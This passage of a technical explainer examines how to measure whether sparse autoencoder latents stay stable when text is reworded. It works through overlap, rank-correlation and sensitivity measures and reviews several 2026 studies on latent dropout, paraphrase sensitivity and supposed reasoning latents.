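Recall is the share of the originally active latents that stay active after the text is changed, and precision falls when new latents appear. Suppose 50 latents are active on the original, 80 are active on the changed text, and 45 are active on both. Recall is 0.90, precision is 0.56 and Jaccard similarity is 0.53. Nearly all of the original latents stayed active and 35 new ones appeared, but the Jaccard value alone would suggest that about half the interpretation was lost.

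### Two rewordings of one list

None of these set measures uses the order of the latents, but people who read a list of the strongest latents usually start at the top. Let the ten strongest latents on a sentence be a to j, and consider two rewordings:

| Text | Ten strongest latents, in order |
|---|---|
| Original | a b c d e f g h i j |
| Rewording 1 | b a c u d e g f v h |
| Rewording 2 | u v c d e f g h i j |

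Rewording 1 loses the weakest two latents, i and j, and reorders some of the others. Rewording 2 loses the strongest two, a and b, and leaves the rest in place. Each shares eight latents with the original, so overlap, precision and recall are all 0.8 and Jaccard similarity is 0.67.

Spearman correlation compares the positions of n items in two lists. With d as the difference between an item's two ranks, and no ties, it is:

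ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Under rewording 1, two pairs of adjacent latents among the eight shared ones swap ranks, so Σd² = 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/504 = 0.95. Kendall correlation is the share of all pairs that keep the same order minus the share that reverse. Two of the 28 pairs reverse, so it is 26/28 − 2/28 = 0.86.

Under rewording 2, the shared latents keep their order and both correlations are 1, even though the two strongest latents have disappeared. A correlation computed only over shared latents does not measure the loss of other latents, so a paper that reports only this figure may describe a badly damaged code as stable.

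One fix is to include every latent that appears in either list and rank those missing from a list as tied for last. Spearman correlation then falls to 0.71 for rewording 1 and −0.41 for rewording 2. This penalizes missing latents heavily, partly because a latent outside the top ten may really be eleventh. Using the true ranks is better if the raw scores are available.

Rank-biased overlap, a measure from research on search engines, avoids the problem by comparing the lists at every depth. Let A_d be the share of the top d latents that the lists have in common:

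RBO = (1 − p) · Σ_d p^(d−1) · A_d

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight declines with depth. For rewording 1, A₁ is 0 because the top latents differ, A₂ and A₃ are 1, and A₁₀ is 0.8. With p = 0.9, depths one to ten account for 65% of the total weight. If we assume agreement stays at 0.8 beyond depth ten, the result is 0.76 for rewording 1 and 0.56 for rewording 2.

| Measure | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 |
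|---|---|---|
| Overlap ratio, precision, recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Spearman, shared latents only | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Kendall, shared latents only | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Spearman, missing latents tied for last | 0.71 | −0.41 |
| Kendall, missing latents tied for last | 0.62 | −0.12 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Rank-biased overlap is probably the best single measure for someone who reads only the top of a list. However, all the rank measures count a swap between latents at 7.31 and 7.30, which a tiny change can cause, as much as a swap between latents at 40 and 7.

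### The choice of k, ties and the zero point

A small k makes the overlap ratio coarse. With k = 8, losing one latent lowers the ratio by 0.125. A large k includes the weak latents near the cutoff, which are the most likely to flip. Li and colleagues set k to the number of latents active on the attack's unrelated target text, so k varies from pair to pair.

This rule can create ties at zero. Suppose k is 50 but only 30 latents are active on the text under attack. The other 20 places in the top 50 then go to latents with a value of zero, and the software determines which of the many thousands it picks. If it picks them in dictionary order, it may choose much the same ones for the original and the changed text, which could inflate overlap by as much as 0.4. Ranking raw scores avoids this, as does limiting k to the size of the smaller active set.

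An overlap of zero is also the wrong baseline for unrelated prompts. Two random sets of 50 latents from a dictionary of 131,072 would share 0.02 latents on average, but unrelated prompts share far more because some latents are active on almost any text. A fixed ending, such as the one Li and colleagues append, probably adds shared latents that respond to the ending itself. Li and colleagues selected unrelated pairs whose starting overlap was below 0.30, and raised the limit to 0.35 for Gemma 2 2B. This suits their test of how far an attack can raise the overlap, but it means those pairs can't be used to estimate the typical overlap between unrelated texts.

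A tester can estimate this baseline, o₀, from randomly chosen unrelated pairs, with the same template, token position and rule for k, and then rescale:

adjusted overlap = (o − o₀) / (1 − o₀)

With a baseline of 0.25, an overlap of 0.80 becomes 0.73 and an overlap of 0.30 becomes 0.07. The loss rate is also worth recomputing without the latents that are nearly always on. If 12 of the 50 active latents in the earlier example are nearly always on and none of them flipped, the 10 losses fall among the other 38, and the rate rises from 20% to 26%.

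### What happens when a prompt becomes more specific

If latents behaved like a list of properties, adding "yellow" to a prompt about a shovel would add latents for the colour and keep those for the shovel. Bolik and colleagues tested this in two settings.

They trained SAEs on synthetic activations, each a sum of known directions. They compared the set of latents active for two directions combined to the union of the sets active for each direction alone. In their small set-up, precision, recall and Jaccard similarity were mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. When the dictionary was too narrow, recall dropped while precision stayed near 1, so the combined input failed to activate some expected latents but seldom activated unexpected ones. In a larger set-up, all three measures were poor until the dictionary had enough latents.

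For real language models, they built 200 sequences of phrases in which a noun gains up to five adjectives, placed each phrase in the sentence "This is a …", and recorded the latents active on the noun's tokens. The lost-latent rate is the share of latents active for the bare noun that are no longer active for the longer phrase. It was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with each adjective, usually most with the first, and often rose with depth in the model. In the deeper layers, a single adjective removed about half of the latents.

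The SAEs covered Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The GPT-2 SAEs use TopK, which fixes the number of active latents, so new latents must displace old ones. But the Gemma SAEs, which use thresholds, showed the same trend, so this limit cannot be the main explanation.

The severity of a 20% to 60% loss depends on what the lost latents tracked. Some may have tracked nouns that directly follow "a", and those should switch off when an adjective comes between the two. The loss between two unrelated nouns in the same sentence would also be a useful baseline for judging the rate.

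Bolik and colleagues checked whether the lost latents had appeared earlier by running each layer's SAE on the activations of the layers before it. In the middle layers of the Gemma models and GPT-2, typically 50% to 80% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, and in Gemma this was mostly on the noun itself. So the model may already have used the information, and someone who reads only one layer would miss it. This evidence is indirect, because an SAE trained on one layer may not give reliable results on another.

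Bolik and colleagues also found that, in the smallest Gemma model, around 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had raw scores on the noun between −θ and θ, where θ is the latent's threshold. They call this range "near-zero" and take the result as a sign that the latents faded and that the model did not actively suppress them. But a latent with a threshold of 5.0 and a score of −4.9 would also count as near-zero, so the result doesn't show that most of these latents narrowly missed the cutoff.

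They set θ to 0.1 for SAEs without learned thresholds, which may explain some of the differences between models. Mistral's SAE uses ReLU, so a lost latent could count as near zero only if its score fell between −0.1 and 0, and nearly all of them counted as negative. In GPT-2, few lost latents counted as negative or near zero, as one would expect if other latents had outranked them while their own scores were still above 0.1.

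Two familiar explanations did not account for the losses. The first is that latent directions are not exactly perpendicular, so adding content along some of them can lower the scores of others. When Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of latent directions to the Gemma activations, the losses were substantial but occurred mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the losses from adjectives grew with depth. The second is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one and switches it off. The Gemma SAEs use a training method meant to reduce absorption, yet their losses were broadly similar to those of the other SAEs.

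In the same study, Bolik and colleagues ranked the members of each category by the Jaccard similarity between their active sets and the active set of the category's name, then compared the rankings with human ratings of how typical each member is (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). The Spearman correlations were close to zero for most categories. Similarity between the models' raw activations matched the ratings no better, so the mismatch probably comes from the models rather than the SAEs. Overlap can still show that a code has changed, but its value does not measure how much meaning two texts share.

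### When the replacement is nearly the same latent

Every measure so far counts a lost latent the same way whether its replacement concerns the same subject or an unrelated one. But replacing a latent labelled "parents" with one labelled "mothers and fathers" hardly changes a reader's interpretation.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare latents from SAEs that differ only in the random seed of their training. They describe three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two latents' directions. Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when one removes each latent's contribution. Activation similarity is high when the two latents are strong on the same inputs. With h_j and h_k as the latents' values and E as the average over inputs, it is:

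ρ(j, k) = E[h_j · h_k] / √(E[h_j²] · E[h_k²])

Two SAEs can provably have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even if both reconstruct the activations perfectly.

This matters for swaps inside one dictionary, although Suvorikova and colleagues did not study them. Suppose two latents have the same direction, but one is active on a capitalised word and the other on the same word in lower case. Changing the word's case swaps which latent is active. The two are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Their causal similarity is also 0, because its formula multiplies the two latents' output changes on the same input, and at least one of those changes is always zero. Only decoder similarity identifies them as near-duplicates, so it is the sensible choice for judging a swap.

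Decoder similarity can miss some duplicate latents. Two latents with perpendicular decoder directions have a similarity of 0, but later layers may respond identically to both directions. To catch these duplicates, a tester could remove the lost latent's contribution on the original text and its replacement's contribution on the changed text, then compare the effects on the model's output.

Two latents can also match to varying degrees, and the match need not be symmetric. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then compute how best to distribute the mass of one dictionary over the similar latents of another. In SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, they found two latents that both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of one latent's mass went to the other,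 but this made up only 54.76% of the receiving latent's mass, because the receiving latent was about 1.8 times as large. If the larger latent replaced the smaller one, the new label might still be true but less specific.

These shares depend on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues found a significant difference between stories about families and stories about animals in 91 of 120 tests, so a list of near-duplicates compiled on one kind of text may be wrong for another.

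Suppose that in the first example 4 of the 10 lost latents have a replacement with a decoder similarity above 0.9. Excluding those 4 reduces the loss from 20% of the active set to 12%. The lower figure is fairer for an analyst who reads the whole list of labels. The higher figure applies to an automated monitor that tracks particular latents by index, because it would still miss all 10.

### How large a difference has to be

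If two SAEs get overlap ratios of 0.72 and 0.70 in the same test, knowing how much the result varies with the random seed alone helps us judge whether one is better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this variation for SAEBench, the standard collection of quality tests for SAEs. Each test was run five times with different seeds on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so any variation came from the test itself.

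He used the standard deviation s of the five scores to calculate the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at 95% confidence. This difference is 2.776 · √2 · s, or about 3.93 s, where 2.776 is the critical t-value for five runs.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying text from five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
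| Predicting activity from labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Changing one attribute of an entity through its latents | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Damaging one classifier but not related ones by removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score, so a comparison based on one run mostly reflects noise.

None of these tests measures flips or overlap. For a fixed model, SAE and pair of texts, the overlap ratio should be the same every time. Results vary with the choice of texts, the language model that writes the paraphrases, and the random sampling in an adversarial search. Chanin's procedure still applies if the tester repeats the whole test with fresh samples. If the standard deviation is 0.01, two single runs have to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be meaningful, so 0.72 against 0.70 is not enough. Averaging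 five runs for each SAE lowers that threshold to about 0.015, which makes the same gap meaningful.

Low noise doesn't make a measure valid, as Chanin points out, since any repeatable calculation has low noise, however arbitrary it is. He also trained SAEs on synthetic data whose true directions were known. On one SAEBench test, which measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary.

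Training adds further variation. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, each with three different seeds. Only 7 of the 34 measures he examined showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the noise, and four of those seven concerned reconstruction. In one test that classifies text from a single latent, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. Showing that a small design change makes an SAE's code more stable would therefore require several training runs of each design.

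## Whether latents survive a change of wording

Flip rates and overlap ratios describe what happens to a whole list of latents. Someone who relies on a single latent, such as one labelled "harmful requests" in a monitor, needs to know its sensitivity, which is how often it will be active when people express the same thing in other words. Researchers have measured sensitivity by generating new texts that resemble a latent's known examples, and by paraphrasing texts on which the latent is already active. The two methods lead to different conclusions about whether larger SAEs have less reliable latents.

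### Sensitivity of a single latent

Let A_i(x) be 1 if latent i is active on text x and 0 if it is not, and let Q(x) be a distribution over texts with the same relevant meaning as x. The sensitivity of latent i is:

S_i = E_{x: A_i(x)=1} P_{x′∼Q(x)}[A_i(x′) = 1]

S_i is the probability that a latent active on one text is also active on another text with the same relevant meaning. Suppose a latent is active on four texts and a tester writes three rewordings of each. If the latent is active on 3, 3, 2 and 0 of the rewordings of the four texts, its sensitivity is 8/12, or 0.67. This average doesn't show that the latent was inactive on all three rewordings of the fourth text.

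Like the labelling procedure, the formula starts only from texts that activate the latent, so it misses texts that should activate the latent but don't. It also doesn't measure the latent's activity on unrelated texts.

Whether a latent survives a change of wording depends on what counts as the same relevant meaning. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a latent is active on a sentence saying that a Densuke watermelon should sell for $600. If the latent tracks watermelons, a list of sorbet ingredients that includes watermelon has the same relevant meaning, even though it isn't a paraphrase. "This luxury fruit will probably fetch $600" is a fair paraphrase, but it doesn't mention a watermelon, so the latent may correctly be inactive on it. The test has to keep the property that the latent tracks fixed, but nobody knows that property in advance, and the latent's label is only a guess at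 it.

### Testing a latent on texts like its own examples

Tian and colleagues leave the label out of their test. If they generated texts from a label and the latent stayed inactive, either the latent or the label could be at fault. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the SAE over 2 million tokens of ordinary text and collect 15 examples that activate the latent. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random sample that favours stronger activations. Each example includes the ten tokens before and after the activating one.
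2. Show the examples to GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked. Ask it for new texts that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only where the examples vary. One request produces ten texts.
3. Run the model and the SAE on the new texts and record whether the latent is active.
4. Calculate the share of the ten texts that activated it, which is the sensitivity score.

The generated texts were less likely to activate the latent when the request included an automatic description of it. Tian and colleagues think such descriptions are often too general.

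Because this test leaves out the label, a high score shows that the latent responds consistently to something, but the label needs a separate test. If a latent labelled "harmful requests" is active only on requests for help with explosives, GPT-4.1-mini will write ten more of those and the latent will score 1.0, even though its label is too broad.

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 passed the filters described below, and most of these scored well. But of the 1,347 whose labels predicted activity well (a score of at least 0.9), 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

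Ten texts give a coarse measurement. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored that low by chance. It would score 0.2 or less less than 0.01% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the 23.

The 82 latents are 6% of the well-labelled group, which is enough to matter for a monitor that uses several latents. Ten latents picked at random from this group would have a 47% chance of including at least one that scored 0.5 or less. The label score predicts sensitivity poorly, with a correlation of only 0.24.

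### The latents that the filters remove

Tian and colleagues tested only latents that activated at least 15 times in the 2 million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of their own examples after these were shortened. Many latents fail the second condition because they activate on a 128-token passage but not on an excerpt of about 20 tokens.

The share of latents removed grows with dictionary size. It averaged 35% in the smaller SAEs from the SAEBench collection. In the larger SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection, it rose from 51% at 65,000 latents to 79% at a million. At a million, an average of 485 out of 2,278 latents remained.

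The filter makes the scores fairer, because a latent that needs a long context would fail on short generated texts even if it were reliable. But the scores then cover only the simpler latents, and the excluded ones may be less reliable on the short prompts that people often type.

It is hard to tell how much the filter raises the scores. An appendix table gives the average sensitivity in SAEBench as 0.830 before the 90% condition and 0.983 after it, but the columns may be mislabelled. The filtered averages lie between 0.978 and 0.987 for every type of SAE, about what one would expect if they were instead the average share of shortened examples that still work, among latents where that share is at least 90%.

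### Do the generated texts really resemble the examples?

A low score indicates a problem with the latent only if the generated texts share the relevant property. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed annotators several activating examples for a latent alongside one new text, without saying where the new text came from. They did this for 102 cases, all involving latents with good labels. In 24 cases the new text was a real activating example, in 16 it was generated for a different latent, and in 62 it was a generated text that had failed to activate the latent.

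The annotators judged 79% of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They rated only one failed text "unrelated". They rated all 16 texts for other latents "weakly related" or "unrelated", so they were not approving everything.

One of the annotators was an author of the paper, and with samples this small, the true gap could be about 20 points instead of 4. Even with a 20-point gap, most of the failures would be on texts that people can't tell from real examples. The generator also wasn't just copying the examples, since a generated text and a real example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two real examples.

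One weakness is that a latent's activity at a token depends on the text before it, and some generated texts have very little. In about 30% of them, at most five tokens came before the word meant to activate the latent, and these texts more often failed to activate it. Eight latents with good labels had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues think the lack of earlier text may explain three of these cases.

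### Paraphrases and the active budget

Huang and colleagues take a text that activates a latent and ask GPT-4o to rewrite it with different words and sentence structure. They then check by hand that each paraphrase keeps the meaning. Their main experiments use TopK SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They call k, the number of latents the SAE may select, the active budget. They count latents as rare if they are active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, and as common if they are active on at least half.

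Developers who train larger SAEs often raise the dictionary size and the active budget together. When Huang and colleagues went from 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 12,288 latents with k = 128, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585. Common latents stayed above 0.95. To separate the two causes, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three budgets, using three random seeds for each:

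| Setting | Average sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.645 |
| k = 64 | 0.591 |
| k = 128 | 0.497 |
| 3,072 latents | 0.575 |
| 6,144 latents | 0.589 |
| 12,288 latents | 0.570 |

Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 points, while changing the width moved it by at most 1.9 points and in no consistent direction. As k rose, reconstruction error at the largest width fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so choosing between these SAEs by reconstruction error would favor the ones whose rare latents are least reliable.

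Absolute sensitivity values depend heavily on the texts. The same SAEs, with 12,288 latents and k = 128, scored 0.585 on one set of 148 pairs and 0.467 on another of 1,712. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of k, so sensitivities from different papers aren't directly comparable.

### Why a small margin leads to dropouts

Huang and colleagues explain the losses by how close a latent's score is to the cutoff. If a_i(z) is latent i's score on activation vector z and c_i(z) is the cutoff that it has to beat, its margin is:

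m_i(z) = a_i(z) − c_i(z)

The cutoff is the latent's own threshold in a JumpReLU SAE and the k-th largest score among the other latents in a TopK SAE, so the TopK cutoff changes from text to text. The SAE selects the latent if its margin is positive. A TopK SAE with a ReLU also requires the latent's score to be positive.

Suppose a paraphrase changes the margin by η. The latent drops out if η is below −m_i. If η roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of this is:

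P(drop) = Φ((−m_i − μ) / σ)

With μ = −0.5 and σ = 1, a latent with a margin of 0.3 drops out 58% of the time, and one with a margin of 3.0 drops out 0.6% of the time. A negative μ is realistic because the test includes only latents that scored high on the original text, and their scores will tend to be lower on another text. Huang and colleagues found such a drop in a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, where the latents closest to the threshold had an average margin of 0.10 on the original and −0.34 on the paraphrase.

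The top few scores are usually far apart, but scores further down the ranking are closer together, so a larger k puts the cutoff where the gaps are smaller. Huang and colleagues found that the k-th and the next score differed by less than 0.01 for 10% of texts with k = 32, 27% with k = 64 and 54% with k = 128, regardless of width.

The dropout rates quoted earlier come from sorting the latents into eight equal groups by margin. The rate was 94.1% in the group nearest the cutoff and 0.6% in the group farthest from it. In the JumpReLU SAE, the corresponding rates were 61.8% and 1.5%.

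The 94.1% is probably too high for latents that were really active. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs of texts. This suggests that the groups include every latent in the top 128, even those with negative scores that the ReLU set to zero. Huang and colleagues say elsewhere that a substantial share of the latents that left the top k were of this kind.

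They also report how well the margin separates latents that drop out from those that stay, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result for this layer is 0.728, whereas the eight groups alone would imply about 0.90. In six other layers of GPT-2, it ranged from 0.747 to 0.850. The margin is therefore useful for flagging latents at risk, but it doesn't reliably predict which ones a given paraphrase will remove.

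### An attempted repair

If latents drop out because others overtake them at the cutoff, one could train the autoencoder to preserve their ranking. Huang and colleagues add a penalty that uses pairs of a text and its paraphrase. For each latent active on the original, they compare its score on the paraphrase with a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The penalty applies unless the latent's score is higher by at least 0.01.

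They tested this on the 1,712 pairs they had not used to choose the method or its settings. The sensitivity of rare latents rose by 8.83 points, from 0.467 to 0.555. The reconstruction error was almost unchanged, at 0.888 compared with 0.880.

A cruder method, which forces a wide gap at the cutoff on every text, halved the crowding but quadrupled the reconstruction error. It also lowered the sensitivity of rare latents by 15.6 points on the smaller set of pairs.

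The improvement was small or absent in other models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already 0.929 for rare latents, and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B. In GPT-2, a rare latent still disappears under 45% of the held-out paraphrases after the repair.

### Does a wider dictionary make latents less reliable?

Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. Across 29 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. It also fell with width in all seven types of SAE they took from SAEBench, including the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones to avoid the problems of scaling.

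At a fixed width, they found that SAEs with more active latents had higher sensitivity, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts | New texts resembling 15 activating examples | Paraphrases of a text that activates the latent |
| Main SAEs | JumpReLU, 65,000 to 1 million latents | TopK, 3,072 to 12,288 latents |
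| Where the latent must be active | On a token | On the average of up to 64 token vectors |
| Rarest latents in the results | Active on about 1 token in 133,000 | Active on 1 vector in 200 |

The two studies may disagree about width mostly because they tested different ranges. Tian and colleagues' decline of about 7 points came over a sixteenfold increase in width, a little under 2 points per doubling. Huang and colleagues' main experiment covers only two doublings, in small dictionaries for a small model. In their check on Gemma 2 9B, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.672 to 0.647 between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, with k fixed at 64. That is just over 1 point per doubling, so the two studies are closer than their headline results suggest.

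The disagreement about the number of active latents is harder to explain, but it is more likely to come from which cases the studies count than from their selection rules. Ten of the 15 examples in Tian and colleagues' test are the texts that activate the latent most strongly, so it is well above the cutoff on them. A larger active set then makes it easier for the latent to be active on a similar text. Huang and colleagues count every text on which the latent is active, and a larger k adds texts on which it is barely above the cutoff. Different selection rules can't be the whole reason, because Tian and colleagues saw the same general trend across SAE types, including TopK, although those results were noisier.

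Suppose a latent ranks 20th on text A and 30th on its paraphrase, and 100th on text B and 150th on its paraphrase. With k = 32, only text A counts, and the sensitivity is 1. With k = 128, both texts count, but the latent falls outside the top 128 on B's paraphrase, so the sensitivity is 0.5 even though the latent behaves the same on text A. Some of the 14.8-point fall may therefore come from counting weaker activations. Reporting sensitivity separately for strong and weak activations would show how much.

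Averaging the token vectors also changes which latents are tested. Before the selection rule is applied, a latent's score is a linear function of the activation vector plus a constant, so its score on the average vector is the average of its scores. A latent that scores 20 on the word "watermelon" and −1 on each of the other 63 tokens averages −0.67 and counts as inactive, while one that scores 0.5 on every token counts as active. Huang and colleagues' results therefore lean towards latents that respond weakly across a whole passage, whereas Tian and colleagues' results cover latents that respond at particular tokens, which is how people normally interpret SAE latents.

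### Latents that ought to change

Some latents encode a word, a spelling or a grammatical form, and they should switch off when a paraphrase removes it. The same edit can be a fair test of one latent and an unfair test of another:

| Edit | Latent that should switch off | Latent that should stay active |
|---|---|---|
| "colour" becomes "color" | British spelling | Colours |
| "however" becomes "but" | The word "however" | Contrast between two claims |
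| "Can you send it?" becomes "Please send it." | Questions | Requests |

A paraphrase test would mark every latent in the middle column as unreliable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may encode wording, and one of their examples shows how hard it is to tell these from unreliable latents. The original text begins "Story highlights Tyka Nelson says", and the paraphrase begins "Tyka Nelson reveals", which drops what looks like a heading from a news page. One latent fell from rank 128 to rank 205 and left the top 128. If it tracked headings of this kind, the drop was correct, but the example gives no label for the latent, so there is no way to tell.

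Tian and colleagues' test handles such latents better, because they tell GPT-4.1-mini that the shared trait may be a grammatical structure or a formatting element. Their prompt includes the example of a latent that responds to the word "resource" in both code and prose, and all the sample answers contain that word. A latent like this can score 1.0 on similar texts but close to 0 when the text is paraphrased.

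Running both tests on the same latent would be useful. A high score on similar texts and a low one under paraphrase would suggest that the latent tracks a surface form, which its label needs to describe. A low score on similar texts would suggest that the latent is unreliable whatever its label.

### Supposed "reasoning" latents

Several research groups have looked for latents that represent reasoning, usually by comparing a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with its activations on other text and keeping the latents that differ most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such latents represent reasoning. They required a reasoning latent to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to not respond to stock phrases that appear without any reasoning, and to stay stable when someone rewords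 the reasoning without changing its logic.

One study took the 100 strongest candidate latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into ordinary web text. In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active, though for some the effect was small.

They then examined 248 of the candidates that had passed this test. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro read each latent's strongest examples, guessed what it tracked and wrote possible counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that contained the suspected pattern, which counted as valid if the latent reached more than half of its maximum activation on the original reasoning. Others were paraphrases of the reasoning that avoided the pattern, which counted if the latent stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended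 after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three valid counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent.

Many latents that seemed to represent reasoning turned out to track phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". If such a latent switches off under paraphrase, that is a failure under the label "reasoning" but correct under the label "phrases that introduce an explanation". The paraphrase test then shows that the "reasoning" label was wrong, though the latent itself may be reliable. The remedy is a new label, and training a more stable SAE would not help.

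Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparse training might favour such latents. In their model, the activation on reasoning text has a fixed cue of strength a along one direction, such as a recurring phrase. It also has a variable part of strength b spread over n other directions, which covers the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. A sparsity penalty of size λ lowers every coordinate by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. The expected share of the variable part's squared size that survives is at most:

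√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9 for any n. The variable part keeps at most 48% of its squared size when n = 100, and at most 0.3% when n = 900, because each coordinate is then too small to survive. The model assumes an ideal dictionary, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

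The count of 0 out of 248 does not measure sensitivity. The search looks for a few paraphrases that silence the latent, and it could find them even if the latent stayed active on 95% of ordinary rewordings. Gemini 3 Pro also proposed the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. A good control would run the same procedure on latents with uncontroversial labels, such as the name of a city. If it rejected those too, the zero would be much weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by this kind of comparison, and reasoning may still be spread over many latents.

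### Latents that never change

An SAE whose code never changes passes every paraphrase test, and a single latent can also score well without responding to meaning. A latent that is active on a random 60% of texts has a sensitivity of 0.6. The near-perfect scores of Huang and colleagues' common latents are less impressive because those latents are active at least half of the time.

Huang and colleagues check for this by testing rare latents on paraphrases of unrelated texts:

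| SAE | Active on a paraphrase of the same text | Active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.690 | 0.452 | 0.238 |
| After the repair | 0.755 | 0.507 | 0.248 |

The repair made rare latents more active on the right paraphrases, but it increased their activity on the wrong ones almost as much. Most of the gain may therefore come from latents being active more often overall. However, the difference in activity between right and wrong paraphrases, as a share of its maximum possible value, rose from 0.43 to 0.50.

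The 0.452 is surprising because these latents are active on at most 5% of ordinary activation vectors. Averaging over tokens probably produces vectors that activate the same few latents on almost any text, which is another reason to be cautious about the sensitivity figures.

A better test would also change the property that the latent is supposed to track and check that the latent responds. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for SAEs trained on image models. The test uses pairs of pictures, made with an image editor, that differ in one attribute. In 2,933 pairs, a bird changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. In 2,534 pairs, an object such as an umbrella disappears from a scene.

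They match each attribute to a small group of latents, using photographs that people have annotated. They count the group as active if at least one of its latents is. For each pair, δ_add is the change in the state of the group matched to the added attribute: 1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing happens. δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add and Δ_rem, and the main score is:

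TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose that in ten pairs the group for the added attribute switches on six times and off once, and the group for the removed attribute switches off five times and on once. Then Δ_add = 0.5, Δ_rem = −0.4, and the TAPAScore is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. The maximum score is 2, or 1 for the scenes, because the editor only removes objects from them.

A separate stability score measures the average size of the change in groups matched to attributes the editor did not change. Groups that are always active would have perfect stability but a TAPAScore of 0. Groups that switch at random would also have a TAPAScore near 0, because their gains and losses cancel out, but their stability would be poor. In the experiments, untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to 0 on TAPAScore, as they should.

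The stability score averaged 0.21 for the birds and 0.12 for the scenes, where 0 is perfect. Klotz and colleagues describe this as low drift, but if the average covers all 80 object categories, 0.12 means that removing one object changed the state of nine or ten other groups. Most categories are absent from both pictures in a pair, so their groups should have been easy to keep stable. Some of the drift may come from editing errors, since a blind recheck suggested that up to about 10% of the bird pairs were faulty.

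Klotz and colleagues found that larger TopK dictionaries matched the bird annotations better, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. When they fixed the dictionary at 1,024 latents and varied the active budget, the match was best with 32 or fewer active latents and got worse beyond that. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding about large budgets, although the two studies used different models and measures.

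The method depends on the annotations. One group of latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to birds that were orange underneath. The latents may track orange in general, or the annotation may be too specific for them.

The same approach should work for text. To test a latent labelled "refund requests", one could reword "Could I have a refund?" as "I'd like my money back", and separately edit the original to "Could I have a receipt?" A good latent is active on the rewording and inactive on the edit. A latent that is active on 95% of such rewordings and 90% of such edits would pass a paraphrase test, but it is probably responding to polite requests in general.

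## Whether the latents changed more than the model did

Flip rates, overlap ratios and sensitivity compare codes only with other codes, not with the model's own activations. They therefore can't distinguish an SAE whose codes change too much after a rewording from one whose codes correctly reflect a change in the model's activations.

To tell these cases apart, a tester needs a separate measure of how much the model changed. The usual options are the distance between activation vectors, a probe for the concept of interest, and the model's output distribution, but each can miss changes that matter.

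### Distance between activations

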